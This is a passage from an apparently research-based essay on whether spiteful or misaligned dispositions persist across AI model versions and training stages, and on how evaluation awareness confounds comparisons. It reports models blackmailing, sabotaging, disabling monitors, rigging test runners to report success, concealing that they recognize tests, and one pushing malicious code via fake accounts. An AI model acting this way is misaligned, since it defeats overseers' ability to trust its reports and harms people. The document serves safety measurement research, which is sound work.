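*The Moving Target* also ignores direction when it averages the changes between generations of open models, but it estimates how much of the average is noise. For each benchmark and wording, the researchers combined the three generations' results into a single rate, then simulated scores for all three at that rate. Neighboring generations differed by an average of 2.2 points in the simulations and 8.0 points in the actual results. Only one simulation in a thousand produced an average above 3.3 points.

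The simulation treats the three wordings of each question as independent, which they are not, but correcting this wouldn't eliminate the drift. Even if three wordings gave no more information than one, the expected noise would rise only by a factor of √3, to about 3.8 points, which is less than half the observed change. Differences in model size don't explain the result either, since the average change was 7.7 points where the size stayed the same and 8.5 where it didn't.

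Of the changes, 47.5% were declines, so the models weren't steadily improving. Some changes reversed. On a test of social bias, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% to 65.0% in one generation and fell to 43.0% in the next. Someone who compared only the first and third generations would see a change of about 2 points and conclude that the model had hardly changed.

The 8-point figure may not hold for other models or traits. None of the models had more than 12 billion weights, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. Four of the five benchmarks were nonstandard versions, and two of those used labels generated by simple rules. Each benchmark had just 200 questions, and none measured spite.

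The researchers also kept only the total scores, not the answers to each question. Nobody can now pair the answers as Kaplan did, so we can't tell whether a generation changed its answers to a few kinds of question or to many.

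## Do dispositions survive further training?

Comparing two releases rarely shows which part of the training made them differ. Experiments can, because researchers choose each training step. They give a model a disposition, or measure one it already has, then train it on something else and measure again. They also need a control, which is a copy of the model that gets the same later training but never had the disposition.

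Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy on spiteful replies and another on ordinary ones. In a money-burning game, the spiteful copy then pays to hurt a stranger in 30% of trials and the control in 2%. Both copies next get identical training in computer programming. Here are four possible results:

| Result | Spiteful copy | Control copy | Share of the difference that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% → 30% | 2% → 2% | 100% |
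| B | 30% → 12% | 2% → 2% | 36% |
| C | 30% → 2% | 2% → 2% | 0% |
| D | 30% → 30% | 2% → 30% | 0% |

The last column gives the gap between the copies after the programming training as a percentage of the gap before it. For result B, that is (12 − 2)/(30 − 2), or 36%.

In result D, the programming training made the control spiteful too, so the other copy's history no longer makes a difference. Researchers who left out the control would see 30% both before and after that training and report that the spite had persisted unchanged.

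In Result C, the spite has disappeared from the money-burning game, but it could remain in situations unlike the later training, so researchers should test for it there. They can also briefly train both copies on spiteful replies. If the formerly spiteful copy relearns spite faster than the other copy learns it, part of the cause was still in its weights.

Lu and colleagues' refusal experiment followed most of this design, but many studies stop after the first measurement. Those studies can show that a trait spreads from the training examples to new situations, but not that it survives further training.

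### How far a narrow lesson spreads

The best-known example of bad behavior spreading from one task to another is emergent misalignment. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by asserting that humans should be enslaved. According to Nature Asia, the effect appeared in several leading models, including GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it is still unclear how the behavior spreads.

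A much smaller dataset can have a similar effect on traits close to spite. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on personality questionnaires. Each training example was a statement followed by the answer that a highly Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would give. The Machiavellian dataset had only 36 items. Half of the answers in each dataset were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model couldn't do well just by learning to agree. The researchers trained versions of each model for each trait, for all three together and for the opposite of each, which made 56 models in total.

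They then tested the models on different questionnaires, moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie. The Machiavellian versions changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Psychopathy (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 |
| Not enjoying others' suffering (1–5) | 4.64 | 2.39 |
| Approves of harm in dilemmas where no benefit justifies it | 22% | 54% |
| Lies that gain points at another's expense (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 |

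The measure in the third row is the closest to spite. None of the Machiavellian training was meant to teach models to enjoy other people's pain, but the trained models reported enjoying it far more. This supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's concern that training a model on one trait can also strengthen others that tend to occur with it. But the models varied a lot on this measure, with a standard deviation of 1.33.

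Lulla and colleagues point out that every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, even those trained to be psychopathic or narcissistic, partly because the models started out higher on that trait. Training for psychopathy raised psychopathy by 1.42 points and Machiavellianism by 1.23, so the targeted trait did change more.

The study compared the dark versions with untouched models, not with copies trained on neutral questionnaires. Still, training on the same statements with the opposite answers lowered the dark-triad scores, so the effect depended on what the answers expressed and not just on training. A larger weakness is that most of the measures are questions about the model itself or about imaginary dilemmas, and the answers are a poor guide to what it will do. The study also included no further training, so it is unknown whether a week of ordinary fine-tuning would have erased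 the change.

### Cheating doesn't always turn into malice

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did include a later stage of training. They studied reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program skip its tests. They trained a model on documents that described such tricks, then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims.

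The researchers then applied safety training based on ordinary conversations. Afterward, the model behaved well in conversation (result C) but still misbehaved as an agent (nearer to result A). A developer who compared the versions only by chatting with them would conclude that the bad disposition had gone.

As with the blackmail by Claude 4 models, the most likely explanation is that the safety training didn't cover work as an agent. When Anthropic later added descriptions of tools to its safety-training conversations, misbehavior in agent scenarios fell substantially, even though the tools were irrelevant to the user's request. Tests for spite after each stage of training should therefore include both conversations and tasks in which the model can act.

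Other teams have had trouble reproducing the spread from cheating to malice. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. All the models learned to cheat on programming problems, but broader misbehavior appeared only in some models and some runs. It occurred at low rates, mostly as disabling a monitor or framing a colleague.

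In another 2026 experiment, learning to cheat had almost no effect on other bad behavior. Researchers trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many programming tasks that allowed different ways of cheating, without telling them how to cheat. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, especially ones that resembled the training. But their scores stayed near zero on six tests of sabotage, deception and similar behavior, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

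The team then tried to provoke a broader change by telling the model during training that cheating would be terrible and evil. They expected that a model that cheated anyway might come to see itself as evil. The model kept cheating but otherwise remained harmless. Both models did become broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them directly on examples of bad behavior.

The difference may have arisen because MacDiarmid and colleagues' documents taught their model to treat cheating as a single thing that bad AIs do. But they also found broad misalignment when they only mentioned the tricks in a prompt, so the documents can't be necessary for it. The number of tricks may also matter, since learning one trick may teach a model that it is a cheat, while having to learn dozens may just teach it a set of techniques. Neither explanation has good evidence yet. Published results probably also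 overstate how easily misalignment spreads, since researchers are less likely to write up null results.

A model rewarded for vindictive tactics in one kind of negotiation might learn only a technique for that kind of negotiation. The only way to tell is to test it where the technique brings no benefit.

### Reinforcement learning can replace cooperation with greed

Training can also remove a model's existing disposition. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) started with models that were fairly cooperative in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They renamed the two actions A and B and never mentioned the game's name, so that the models couldn't just repeat textbook answers. Each model then played ten-round games against itself and was trained by reinforcement learning, with its own points as the reward.

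All of the models drifted toward constant defection. The same thing happened in two other games. In one, two players bid for hats, books and balls that were worth more to one player than to the other, and the models learned to bid the maximum for everything. In the other, each player privately knew how much it valued some coins and could send a message before making a proposal. The trained models honestly revealed this value and then asked for all the coins.

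Whatever had made these models cooperative did not survive a reward that favored greed, at least in the games they trained on. The change is not an inevitable effect of reinforcement learning, because the researchers got very different players by changing what the training reinforced:

| What training reinforced | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|
| Own points | Greedy, even with a cooperative partner |
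| Both players' points added together | Cooperative, even with a partner who exploits it |
| Own points, plus helping partners in proportion to how well earlier rounds went | Cooperative, but retaliates |

The method in the last row is Advantage Alignment. It strengthens actions that benefit the partner if earlier rounds went better than usual for the agent, and weakens them if those rounds went worse. Agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and something close to a grim trigger in the bidding game.

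The Center on Long-Term Risk warned in 2023 that training could produce unforgiving punishment by accident. Here a method designed to make agents cooperate produced such punishment in one game but not in another. A developer who introduced such a method between two releases could see cooperation rise and miss that the new version never cooperates again after an opponent defects. The test suggested for Gemini 3, in which the opponent defects only once, would reveal this.

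Piche and colleagues measured each model in the game it had trained on, but the effects of training can extend to other tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to maximize a model's points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. It also became more selfish in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say. It gave more individualistic answers on a standard test of how people weigh their own payoffs against others', and on a questionnaire about narcissism and rivalry.

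One would expect this if training changed how much the model cares about other players, and not only its tactics in one game. But going from generous to selfish only raises s, the measure of spite used earlier, from below zero to zero.

### Would training on rivalry produce spite?

The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on this question with constant-sum games, in which the players' points always add up to the same total, as when two firms compete for a fixed number of customers. One player's gain is then always the other's loss. If the total is C and a player gets x, the other gets C − x, and the utility of a player with spite s is

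x − s(C − x) = (1 + s)x − sC.

The second term is fixed, so the player maximizes x whether s is 0, 0.5 or 5. A purely selfish player and a very spiteful one therefore behave identically and earn the same reward. Training favors neither, so which one a model becomes depends on how it generalizes. Some models might learn to get as much as possible, and others to leave the opponent with as little as possible.

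The two lessons lead to different choices only when the total can change. After training, researchers could ask the model to choose between 10 points for each player and 9 for itself with 2 for the other player. A selfish model would take the 10. A model with s above 1/8 would take the 9, giving up 1 point so that its opponent gets 8 fewer. A fair test would need a control trained on equally competitive games where the total varies, since Jiao and colleagues found that such a game can make a model more selfish.

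The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the center's researchers first considered how a model's early representation of its goals affects later generalization, then investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games leads to spitefulness. The review describes this work as not yet published. It isn't among the publications the center listed for the first half of 2026, which mostly concern how to make a model learn one trait from its training data without picking up others.

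The missing result is especially important because developers increasingly train agents against each other, and many natural tasks for this, such as debates and board games, are constant-sum. If training on these tasks reliably made models even slightly spiteful, each new version trained on them for longer might be a little more spiteful than the last.

### Which traits does reinforcement learning spread?

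Several researchers have tried to predict how traits change during reinforcement learning instead of testing them one by one. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s now stand for how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

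ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance on the right is positive if answers that show the trait tend to be the ones that become more likely.

Suppose 10% of an AI negotiator's messages are vindictive, and one training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. Their share rises to 12%. In the equation, the covariance is 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. This can happen even if the reward doesn't favor vindictiveness itself, for example if vindictive messages are also firmer and firm messages get better prices. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". Their opening example is the widowbird, whose females choose mates with long tails although a long tail doesn't make a male better at defending his territory.

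The equation has a second term for internal readings, because training can change the reading that a given text produces. This happens when a persona vector changes direction, as vectors did during OLMo's pretraining. Soubki and colleagues kept this term at zero by training only the layers after the one they measured.

They tested the equation on a model with half a billion weights that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Questions could come with a hint, such as that another person had suggested answer D, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and some runs had no hints. To measure how easily hints swayed a model, they gave it 512 questions with wrong hints and checked how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

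Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Each question had four options, so following the hints earned more reward than guessing at random, which is right only a quarter of the time. Deference to the hints rose along with correct answers, although training did not directly reward it. The Price equation closely accounted for the change.

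This success is less impressive than it sounds because the equation is true by definition for any training step. The researchers also calculated ω by comparing each version of the model with the next, so they explained changes after the fact rather than forecasting them. The equation is useful for deciding what to test. Before training a successor, testers could check whether the answers that earn high rewards are also more vindictive than average.

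The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts a model's behavior from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning. It found that behavior at that checkpoint already indicates how the model will behave later, but that reinforcement learning can greatly change how common each behavior is. Including each behavior's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. The report compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs. It used the rule from Geodesic's toy model, in which a behavior grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

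If a model has only two ways to behave, one of them with probability π and an advantage of g over the other, the rule implies that

change in log(π/(1 − π)) per batch ∝ π(1 − π)g.

The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when a behavior appears in half the answers, but only about 0.01 when it appears in 1%. Rare behaviors therefore change very slowly at first, even if the reward favors them. With the same advantage, spite that starts in 0.1% of answers needs about nine times as much training to reach 50% as spite that starts in 1%. A model could finish training with almost no sign of spite, and a successor with the same starting point, data and reward could become very spiteful only because the developer trained it for longer.

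Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behavior that never occurs. Soubki and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 8,192 possible pairs of prompts and answers. But pretraining exposes models to a great deal of human spite, so spiteful behavior is unlikely to be completely absent.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common in training, so that developers can change the cause and not only the symptom. Much like *Physics of RL*, the paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what will earn reward and doing it.

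Training on varied tasks could weaken or strengthen spite. A habit of punishing one kind of partner in one kind of market would earn no reward in most other tasks, so varied training should displace it. But a general tendency to make opponents lose would help in every competitive task, so it could spread if those tasks made up much of the training. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction. Companies know the mix of tasks used to train each version of their models, and publishing even the share of competitive tasks would help outsiders predict whether later versions will be more or less spiteful.

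### Does good behavior last any better?

The evidence is also mixed for dispositions that developers want to persist. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that some alignment training generalizes very well, though their results also include examples of poor generalization. That December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly.

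Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios resembling their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The assistant behaved properly in every training example, but its average rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers trained on new answers in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant's actions were the same in both datasets, so most of the further drop must have come from the explanations.

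Quality also mattered for the conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma. A model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehavior rate on the tests was 19% instead of about 1%.

Anthropic also tested whether such gains survive further training. Before the usual fine-tuning, it trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave well, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and behavior continued to improve. But the control without the documents also improved during reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows only that the good disposition survived training that itself encouraged good behavior. It doesn't show what would happen under a reward for greed, such as the one that turned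 Piche and colleagues' cooperative models into defectors.

Good behavior can also depend on the character a model plays. In one scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not named Claude. A company whose customers rename the assistant would want to test it under several names.

Lindsey's remark and Kutasov's results are consistent if a disposition's persistence depends on what the training examples teach. Examples that show only the right action seem to teach the model what to do in similar cases, whereas reasons and a description of the whole character carry over to new ones. The same may be true of bad dispositions. If so, text in which an assistant explains why cheats deserve to suffer would be more dangerous to train on than text in which it only imposes a heavy fine. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test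 it by training a model on each kind of text and comparing how the two models play a money-burning game.

### Passing traits on through generated text

Companies often train a new model on answers written by an older one, called the teacher. Dispositions can pass to the new model this way even if it shares no weights with the teacher.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. This model expressed negative emotions, became confused about the date, and committed blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. Filtering out the training examples that showed a trait worked surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it.

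Date confusion and blackmail came mostly from the teacher. The researchers could remove each trait by having a different teacher answer a small set of prompts, but leaving those prompts out of the training data didn't remove it. This suggests that the original teacher's remaining answers also carried the traits, in a form that filters couldn't detect, and that a few answers from another teacher were enough to counteract them. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

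Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible reasons why filters fail. The simplest is that some examples show a trait too mildly for anyone to notice. A stranger one is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text. For example, a student model trained on lists of numbers written by a spiteful teacher model could become more spiteful.

Subliminal learning requires the teacher and the student to have started from the same weights. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's be w + d, where d is the small change that made the teacher spiteful. On any set of prompts, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is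 the size of the step. The component of this change in the direction of d is proportional to

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject at all therefore pulls the student toward the teacher's weights, or at least never pushes it away. If the student started from different weights, most of the gap between their outputs would have nothing to do with d, and the argument would no longer hold.

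Ordinary imitation doesn't require the two models to share a pretrained model. The questionnaire answers that Lulla and colleagues used changed seven models from three companies, because the trait was visible in the text. A successor trained from scratch could therefore learn spite from an older model's answers if enough of it were visible, including in forms too mild for a filter to catch. A successor built from the same pretrained model as its teacher could also learn it from text that showed no spite.

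Engels and Nanda conclude that a developer should improve the teacher, for example with reinforcement learning, and let it pass on the better behavior. By the same reasoning, if testers know which model wrote a successor's training data, they can measure that model's spite. Its score may predict the successor's better than the previous release's score does.

### The same weights or a new model

Almost all of the experiments above continue training weights that already have the disposition, so they apply only to continuity between checkpoints or between releases made by training an existing model further. In these cases, the disposition persists unless later training removes it. How much of it lasts depends on whether that training covers the situations in which the disposition appears and whether the reward favors, ignores or penalizes it.

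A newly pretrained model starts with random weights, so it has no earlier disposition for later training to preserve. A disposition can reappear in it only if something produces it again, such as the same human writing, text by an older model, or a reward that favors the same behavior. The old model's spite could therefore survive further training and still tell us little about its replacement, and a new model could acquire spite from the same source even if later training had erased it from the old one.

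To measure how path-dependent spite is, researchers could pretrain several small models on the same data from different random starting weights, give each the same later training, and compare their rates of spite. The spread would show how much those rates can differ because of the starting weights alone.

A second experiment would test whether spite can pass to a new model through generated text alone. Researchers would make a spiteful teacher and an ordinary teacher from the same old model, have both answer the same prompts, and discard every prompt to which either gave an openly spiteful answer. They would then fine-tune copies of a newly pretrained model on each teacher's remaining answers. If the copies trained on the spiteful teacher's answers paid to hurt strangers more often than the other copies did, the new model would have inherited the trait without sharing any weights with the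 old one.

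## Can a more capable, more test-aware model be compared with its predecessor?

Developers already rely on continuity between versions when they argue that a new model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undiscovered misalignment is unlikely in current Claude models, partly because of the company's experience with earlier ones. It also lists two limitations of this argument: a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognize that they are probably being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than Anthropic believes.

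A new version of a model usually understands instructions better, has been trained on more text about the tests, runs with different software and writes answers that are harder to grade. Any of these differences can change its spite score even if the model is no more or less spiteful. Testers can deal with most of them through careful design, but a model's awareness that it is being tested is much harder to remove.

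### Capability

A weak model may harm another player simply because it misread the rules. Suppose two versions have exactly the same disposition. When they understand a money-burning game, they pay to hurt a stranger in 2% of trials. When they misunderstand it, they choose at random and cause harm half the time. If the old version understands 80% of trials, it will harm the stranger in

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 50% = 11.6%

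of them. If the new version understands 98%, its rate will be about 3%. Measured spite has fallen by three-quarters, and all that improved was reading comprehension.

The remedy is to ask each model how many points both players would end up with under each option, and to compare the versions only on questions that both understood. If each model were scored on all the questions it understood, the weaker one would be left with the easiest questions. It's better to ask about the points after the model has chosen, because asking beforehand would draw its attention to the harm. Trials in which giving up points harms nobody will reveal many of the remaining mistakes.

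A strong model may hold back from retaliating for strategic reasons, such as building a reputation for restraint that earns it more in later rounds. A successor can therefore look kinder in a repeated game simply because it plans further ahead. One-shot games with no audience remove this incentive.

Capability can also increase measured harm. An older version might have been just as spiteful but unable to work out how to hurt anyone in a complicated task. Testers can give both versions a list of the available actions and their consequences, then test separately whether each version finds the harmful action without help.

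Punitiveness has a similar problem, because Taylor wants tests to distinguish it from desirable deterrence. A more capable model may recommend a smaller fine because it worked out that the smaller fine would deter just as well. If the question states how much each fine would deter, differences in calculating ability matter much less.

### Familiarity

Published tests end up in training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and public code repositories.

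Any paper about a spite test explains which choice counts as spiteful, even though the test has no answer key. A new version of a model may have been trained on such a paper that was published too late to be in the old version's training data.

Testers can add fresh questions, written after both versions finished training and kept private. If the new version scores lower than the old one on the published questions but not on the fresh ones, familiarity with the published questions is the likely explanation. The old version has to answer the fresh questions too, because those questions might be less provoking than the published ones.

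New questions don't help much if a model can recognize the general form of this kind of test. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers filter information about specific tests, training environments and oversight methods out of pretraining data. Cam is confident that this would be somewhat useful but says the reasons rely heavily on intuition, and the research group Geodesic is now running experiments. Filtering would complicate the first comparison after a developer adopted it, because the old version would have been trained on more information about the tests than the new one.

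Developers can themselves make a test familiar to a model by training on it. Taylor points out that measurements of traits such as spite could serve as a training signal, but would then be much less useful as measurements. A developer that wants to train on these measurements and still measure the traits needs a second set of tests that it never trains on.

### Settings

A release's name doesn't show which safeguards or tools came with it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and Mythos is only for approved organizations. A tester who compared the two as if they were successive versions might find a difference in behavior that wasn't caused by a change in weights.

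Even a single document can mix several configurations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. One test of covert influence campaigns used a variant with reduced safety training. These choices are reasonable for finding out what a model could do, but a reader who compares a number from this card with one from an older card could be comparing very different systems.

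The best remedy is to run both versions in both the old and the new software. Suppose the old version threatens a supplier in 6% of tasks in the old software, and its successor does so in 2% of tasks in the new software. If both versions make threats in 6% of tasks in the old software and 2% in the new, the software accounts for the whole change.

Reasoning settings need the same care, since one of Kaplan's models showed a drift with reasoning off that was nearly invisible with it on. "High effort" may mean a few thousand tokens in one release and many more in the next, so matching the labels isn't enough. Testers can give both versions the same token budget, then repeat the test with each version's default setting, which most customers will use.

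### Judges

Many tests use another AI model to judge whether an answer is hostile. A stronger model might express hostility too subtly for the judge to detect. Kaplan argues that this matters less for measuring a change in hostility than for measuring its level, because a judge that makes the same errors before and after an update will affect both scores alike.

To see how far this works, let p be the true share of hostile answers, d the share of hostile answers that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

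f + (d − f)p.

When a tester subtracts one version's score from the other's, the first f cancels, leaving (d − f) times the true change. Suppose the judge detects 80% of hostile answers (d) and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones (f). If true hostility falls from 10% to 4%, the measured rate falls from 10.7% to 6.1%. The tester sees a drop of 4.6 points instead of 6, but gets the direction right.

Kaplan's exception is a change that the judge misses entirely, such as a rise in sarcasm. The argument also fails if d differs between versions. Suppose both versions are hostile 10% of the time, but the new one is subtle enough that the judge detects only 40% of its hostile answers. Its measured rate is then 6.7%, almost the same as if it had become less hostile.

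Games avoid most of this problem because a simple program can record whether a model paid to harm someone. When testers need a judge, they can estimate d for each version by asking it to write some hostile but polite messages, mixing these with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the hostile ones the judge catches. Hostility written on request may be easier to spot than spontaneous hostility, so people should also grade a sample of both versions' answers without knowing which version wrote them.

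### How often do models suspect a test?

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

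What a model writes about being tested doesn't reliably show whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, quotes AISI's earlier tests of Opus 4.6, in which the model recognized tests more often than its predecessor but mentioned it far less. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also voiced awareness less often than an earlier OpenAI model when Apollo Research tested them. Anthropic has also looked for signs of awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activations, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

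| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified tests | Opus 4.6's predecessor: 72% | Opus 4.6: 80% |
| Disclosed awareness of a test | Opus 4.6's predecessor: 11% | Opus 4.6: 2.3% |
| Voiced awareness in Apollo's tests | GPT-5.5 checkpoint: 43% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 16% |
| Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice | Opus 5.5: 36% | Mythos 5.2: 43% |

A tester who read only what the models wrote would conclude that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested than its predecessor. Written reasoning may also become less informative over time. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

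To produce the figures in the last row, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each test transcript. A judge model then scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal signs were connected to something the model did. Cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because comparing versions depends on the effect of awareness as well as how common it is. If neither version changed its behavior when it suspected a test, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance, awareness wouldn't distort the comparison.

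### Less spite, or better recognition?

Let q be the share of trials in which a model recognizes a test, u its rate of spite in those trials, and v its rate in the others. The test measures

qu + (1 − q)v,

but anyone who wants to know how the model will treat real people cares mostly about v.

Suppose the old version recognizes 20% of trials as tests, is never spiteful in those, and is spiteful in 10% of the rest. Its overall rate of spite is 8%. The new version's rate is 2%. It may recognize tests as often as before and be spiteful in only 2.5% of the other trials, which would be a real improvement. Or it may recognize 80% of trials as tests and still be spiteful in 10% of the rest, in which case nothing has changed for the people it deals with.

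At the level of test awareness that AISI reported, a low spite score could in principle mean very little. If a model recognized 96% of trials as tests and showed no spite in those, it would score 2% even if it were spiteful in half of the rest. This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may not believe that it is, or may not act differently if it does.

In a July 2026 security test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated, but that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

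Discarding every trial in which the model mentions a test would not make the two versions comparable. It would leave very few trials for a model like Mythos 5.2, and the model may have recognized some of those as tests without saying so. The scenarios that raise suspicion may also be the most provoking ones, in which case the remaining trials would no longer match those of the old version.

### Does awareness change what models do?

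Test awareness often seems to change a model's behavior little. Knecht and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaplan summarizes, found that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested much more often than earlier models did, and its internal activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but Anthropic found that the effects on its behavior were modest. In Kaplan's own experiments, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as answers to the others.

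Lynch and colleagues saw no clear effect either. In their scenario at an AI lab, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. These samples are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

Other evidence shows that test awareness can greatly affect a model's behavior. Hua and colleagues (2025), also summarized by Kaplan, trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness made models engage in more covert harmful behavior, and that adding it made them engage in less. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate also rose when Anthropic suppressed its signs of suspicion.

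These findings are compatible. Knecht and colleagues' result concerns what models say about being tested, and a model can recognize a test without saying so. Hua and colleagues built a model that was sensitive to tests, which shows that such models are possible, not that they are common. Kaplan also cites Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A successor could therefore get better at recognizing tests without any change in its ability to act on that recognition.

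The effect can also differ between neighboring versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

| Cheating rate | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
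| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

One sentence doubled the apparent improvement between versions. The result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and used a single, fairly obvious trap. On another task, which had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 cheated as well, so its good behavior in the first task may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

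### What the model thinks the test is for

OpenAI researchers have found that a model's guess about the purpose of a test can affect its behavior more than knowing it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

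Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or a wrong one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's sentence, which stated that the benchmark measured behavior, had such a strong effect on Fable 5.2.

Test awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. A model might mistake a money-burning game for a test of whether it can use every option, and burn a stranger's money to show that it can. If its successor correctly guessed that the game measured spite and left the money alone, the spite score would fall even though neither model had wanted to hurt anyone.

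Testers can measure this sensitivity directly by telling both versions in some trials that the game checks their arithmetic, in others that it checks how they treat strangers, and in the rest nothing about its purpose. If the stated purpose changes the new version's choices by 15 points and the old version's by 2, an ordinary comparison between them isn't trustworthy. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have already inferred the purpose without being told.

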